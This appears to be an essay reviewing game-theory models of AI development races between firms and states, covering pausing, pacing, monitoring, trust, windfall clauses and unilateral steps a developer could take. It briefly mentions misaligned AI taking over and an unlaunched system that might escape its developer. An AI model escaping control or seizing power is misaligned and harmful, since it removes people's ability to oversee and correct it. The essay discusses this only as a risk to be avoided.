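At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," Hassabis said. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and asks what would make such coordination possible.

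In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and neither can restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever, and the chance of this may grow as the technology advances. Once both stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

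A firm wants to continue as long as the percentage gain in its profits exceeds the risk of disaster. Suppose another month of development carries a 2 percent chance of disaster and would permanently raise the firm's profits by 3 percent if its rival made no progress. The firm continues, but it wants to stop once the monthly risk reaches 3 percent.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond that point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and then have no reason to continue alone. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this holds in every equilibrium, meaning every pattern of behavior in which neither firm could gain by changing its own plan. They also show that the leading firm goes at least as far as a firm would if its rival had never started.

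These results change when a firm doesn't learn immediately that its rival has stopped. If the delay is too long, stopping first brings little benefit, and both firms may race until disaster is certain. With a shorter delay, they eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first. They can therefore go too far before stopping, by an average amount roughly proportional to the delay.

Trust matters as well. Suppose each firm thinks the other might be a fanatic that will never stop. In a version of the model where both firms would be better off stopping at once, the outcome depends on how likely this seems:

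- If trust is low, both race until disaster.
- At intermediate levels, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, and either pattern can sustain itself.
- If trust is high, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Better monitoring can make matters worse at intermediate levels of trust, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for confirmation instead of stopping first. Detection still helps if it is fast enough.

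This is the most encouraging of the race models so far, but a race that ends is not necessarily safe. In the example, the firms accept a 2 percent risk every month, which adds up to about 22 percent over a year. Because they care only about profits, they go much further than the public would want. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that finished technology is harmless once development stops, but a real company's unlaunched system might escape.

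### When restraint is stable

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* applies similar reasoning to governments. It models two states that each choose either to race toward superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or to pause and develop it as safely as possible. The best choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be.

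In a simplified version, the states are equally matched, a state that races always beats one that pauses, and the winner takes everything. Winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each state. The table shows the first state's expected payoff.

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state pauses** | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| **The state races** | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

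If a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good (C = 1), racing is better whatever the rival does. Once C passes about 2.3, each state wants to pause if the other does, so a moratorium can last without anyone enforcing it. If C is 10, for example, racing against a rival that pauses gives −0.65, while pausing too gives 0.5. For a system with only a 2 percent risk, however, C would have to be at least 24 for a moratorium to last without enforcement.

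The full model has four possible outcomes, which the paper calls worlds:

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause without needing to trust each other.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, either a shared pause or a race can last, depending on what each expects of the other.
- In Subversion, the leading state wants to pause but the weaker one sees a chance to overtake it.

Subversion is a problem for anyone who hopes the front-runner can simply set a good example. A shared pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Some uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because neither side can then be sure that racing ahead would succeed.

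The model's weak point is the value of C, which nobody can observe. The paper cites polls and public statements to argue that governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. But leaders who fear a catastrophe may fear defeat even more, and public concern does not show how they would weigh the two.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down, pause and restart. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than firms can advance capabilities, and disaster becomes possible only when capabilities move ahead of it. They describe a pattern they call pacing, in which tied firms advance together no faster than safety knowledge allows. If one pulls ahead, the other races to catch up, so the first can't expect to keep its lead.

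The firms prefer pacing together to racing together if the risk from racing is at least

(1 − g)(α − β),

where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of top speed, α is how fast a firm's own development raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's development lowers them. If both firms racing would raise profits by 20 percent a year and safety moves at half their top speed, the threshold is a 10 percent chance of disaster a year.

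Even above this threshold, a firm might gain by racing while its rival paces. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing can last when the risk is low, only pacing can last when it is high, and either can last in between. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favor pacing. Pacing is harder when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices.

The 2 percent risk in the worked example could well fall in the range where profit-seeking firms race. A risk that large matters enormously to the public but may be small compared with the profits from moving faster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. Their model also treats the speed of safety research as fixed, although a developer can spend more on that research.

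### Whether greater danger deters

Tan thinks the prospect of a worse catastrophe does nothing to slow the race, while the models of restraint imply that it can stop one. The table of payoffs shows why they differ. If the rival races, both payoffs include −0.15C, so the term cancels and racing is better however large C is. If the rival pauses, only racing brings the danger, so pausing is better when C is large enough. Tan's model assumes the rival races, while in the others a state or firm can influence whether its rival races or pauses.

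The decision therefore depends on how likely the rival is to race. If C is 10, the state should race only if it thinks this chance is above about 73 percent, and if C is 100, only above 97 percent. Greater danger deters racing, but it has less and less effect on a state that is nearly certain its rival will race. Tan gives a similar explanation for his disagreement with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a high enough risk makes cooperation stable. The players in their model are still deciding whether to start a race.

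Events since the summer fall between the two extremes. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its model development, and Anthropic later postponed a training run. Both companies had close rivals at the time, which counts against Tan's prediction that warnings will have no effect. But the pauses were short and partial, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an industry in which no lab thinks it can slow down alone.

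A careful developer's situation differs from those in both kinds of model because its own launch would be safer than its rival's. If the rival is sure to launch with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, launching first with a 2 percent risk lowers the danger by 8 percentage points. The worse the catastrophe, the stronger this reason to hurry. But any developer can believe that it is the safer one. If two companies each put their own risk at 2 percent and the other's at 10, both will rush, and at least one of them is wrong. The most confident company will tend to launch first, as in the unilateralist's curse.

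### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interests, even if it would probably win. They first argue that supporters of racing count too few of the dangers. Besides misaligned AI taking over, a race could end with someone misusing AGI to seize power, or with a nuclear-armed rival starting a war to prevent its own defeat. Rapid disruption might cause societies to break down, or people might gradually hand over control to AIs that do what they are told. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so doubting one doesn't justify dismissing the rest. If five independent dangers each had a 3 percent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 14 percent.

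Winning the race may also be worth less than it seems, since it isn't clear that the winner could dominate the losers. Finally, racing makes a country's rivals more likely to race, while cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, could make them less likely to.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, American leaders who act as if China were racing could provoke the race they fear. AI capabilities are also much harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so each side could misjudge who is ahead, and both might enter a war expecting to win.

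A supporter of racing can reply that intentions are hard to verify and can change quickly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, answered a call to prohibit superintelligence by pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had just announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if an opponent is certain to race, but they don't think anyone can be certain of that.

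A company can reply that its closest rivals are other American companies. Even if China has no interest in racing, if one laboratory stops today, another will probably overtake it within months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is therefore stronger as advice to governments, which can restrain every company in their country, than as advice to one company to stop alone. But it also counts against treating rivals as a reason to go faster. A developer that will not stop alone can still refuse to cut testing, lobby against safety rules or exaggerate how close China is.

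### What one developer can do

A developer that won't pause alone can state the conditions under which it would. Anthropic has made commitments of this kind, but it judges for itself whether the conditions hold. A developer could instead publish a signed promise that names the rivals that matter, the evidence it would accept and the length of the pause. The promise would take effect when the last of those rivals signed the same one, so no firm would have to go first. This would help most at intermediate levels of trust, where firms would otherwise wait for each other. A single holdout could still block the pause, so the promise might include a shorter one if only some rivals sign.

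The developer can also make its pause easy to see. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals need to see a firm's internal progress so that they learn quickly when it has slowed down. A company that delays a launch but keeps training stronger models gives rivals little reason to slow down. Outside evaluators with access to those models could confirm a pause without revealing trade secrets. A developer with a three-month lead could pause for one month, let evaluators confirm it and invite others to follow. If nobody did, it could resume with most of its lead intact.

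Sharing the gains makes losing the race less frightening. Under a windfall clause, companies promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Bova and colleagues add this to the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. If the leader is 0.4 ahead and enmity is 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.5. If the winner must also give away half its profits, to causes that all the teams value at 80 percent as much as their own money, enmity falls to about 0.44 and the leader's safety rises to 0.9. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.81 and the runner-up's from 0.1 to 0.45, because the greater chance of survival more than makes up for the smaller prize.

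Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined. They find that companies gain most from it when the race is most dangerous. The clause's main weakness is enforcement, since a company that wins the race may be powerful enough to ignore the courts. The clause is also better at sharing profits than power. A government that fears military defeat would want guarantees about how the winner will use AI, which money can't provide.

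Lastly, a developer can make a rival safer by giving it its best safety methods. If that lowers the rival's launch risk from 10 to 5 percent, the developer can wait a year if the chance of being overtaken is below 25 percent, instead of 11 percent. A rival with a safer system may launch sooner, which would undo some of the benefit. But sharing the methods requires no agreement, and it reduces the harm if the rival launches first.
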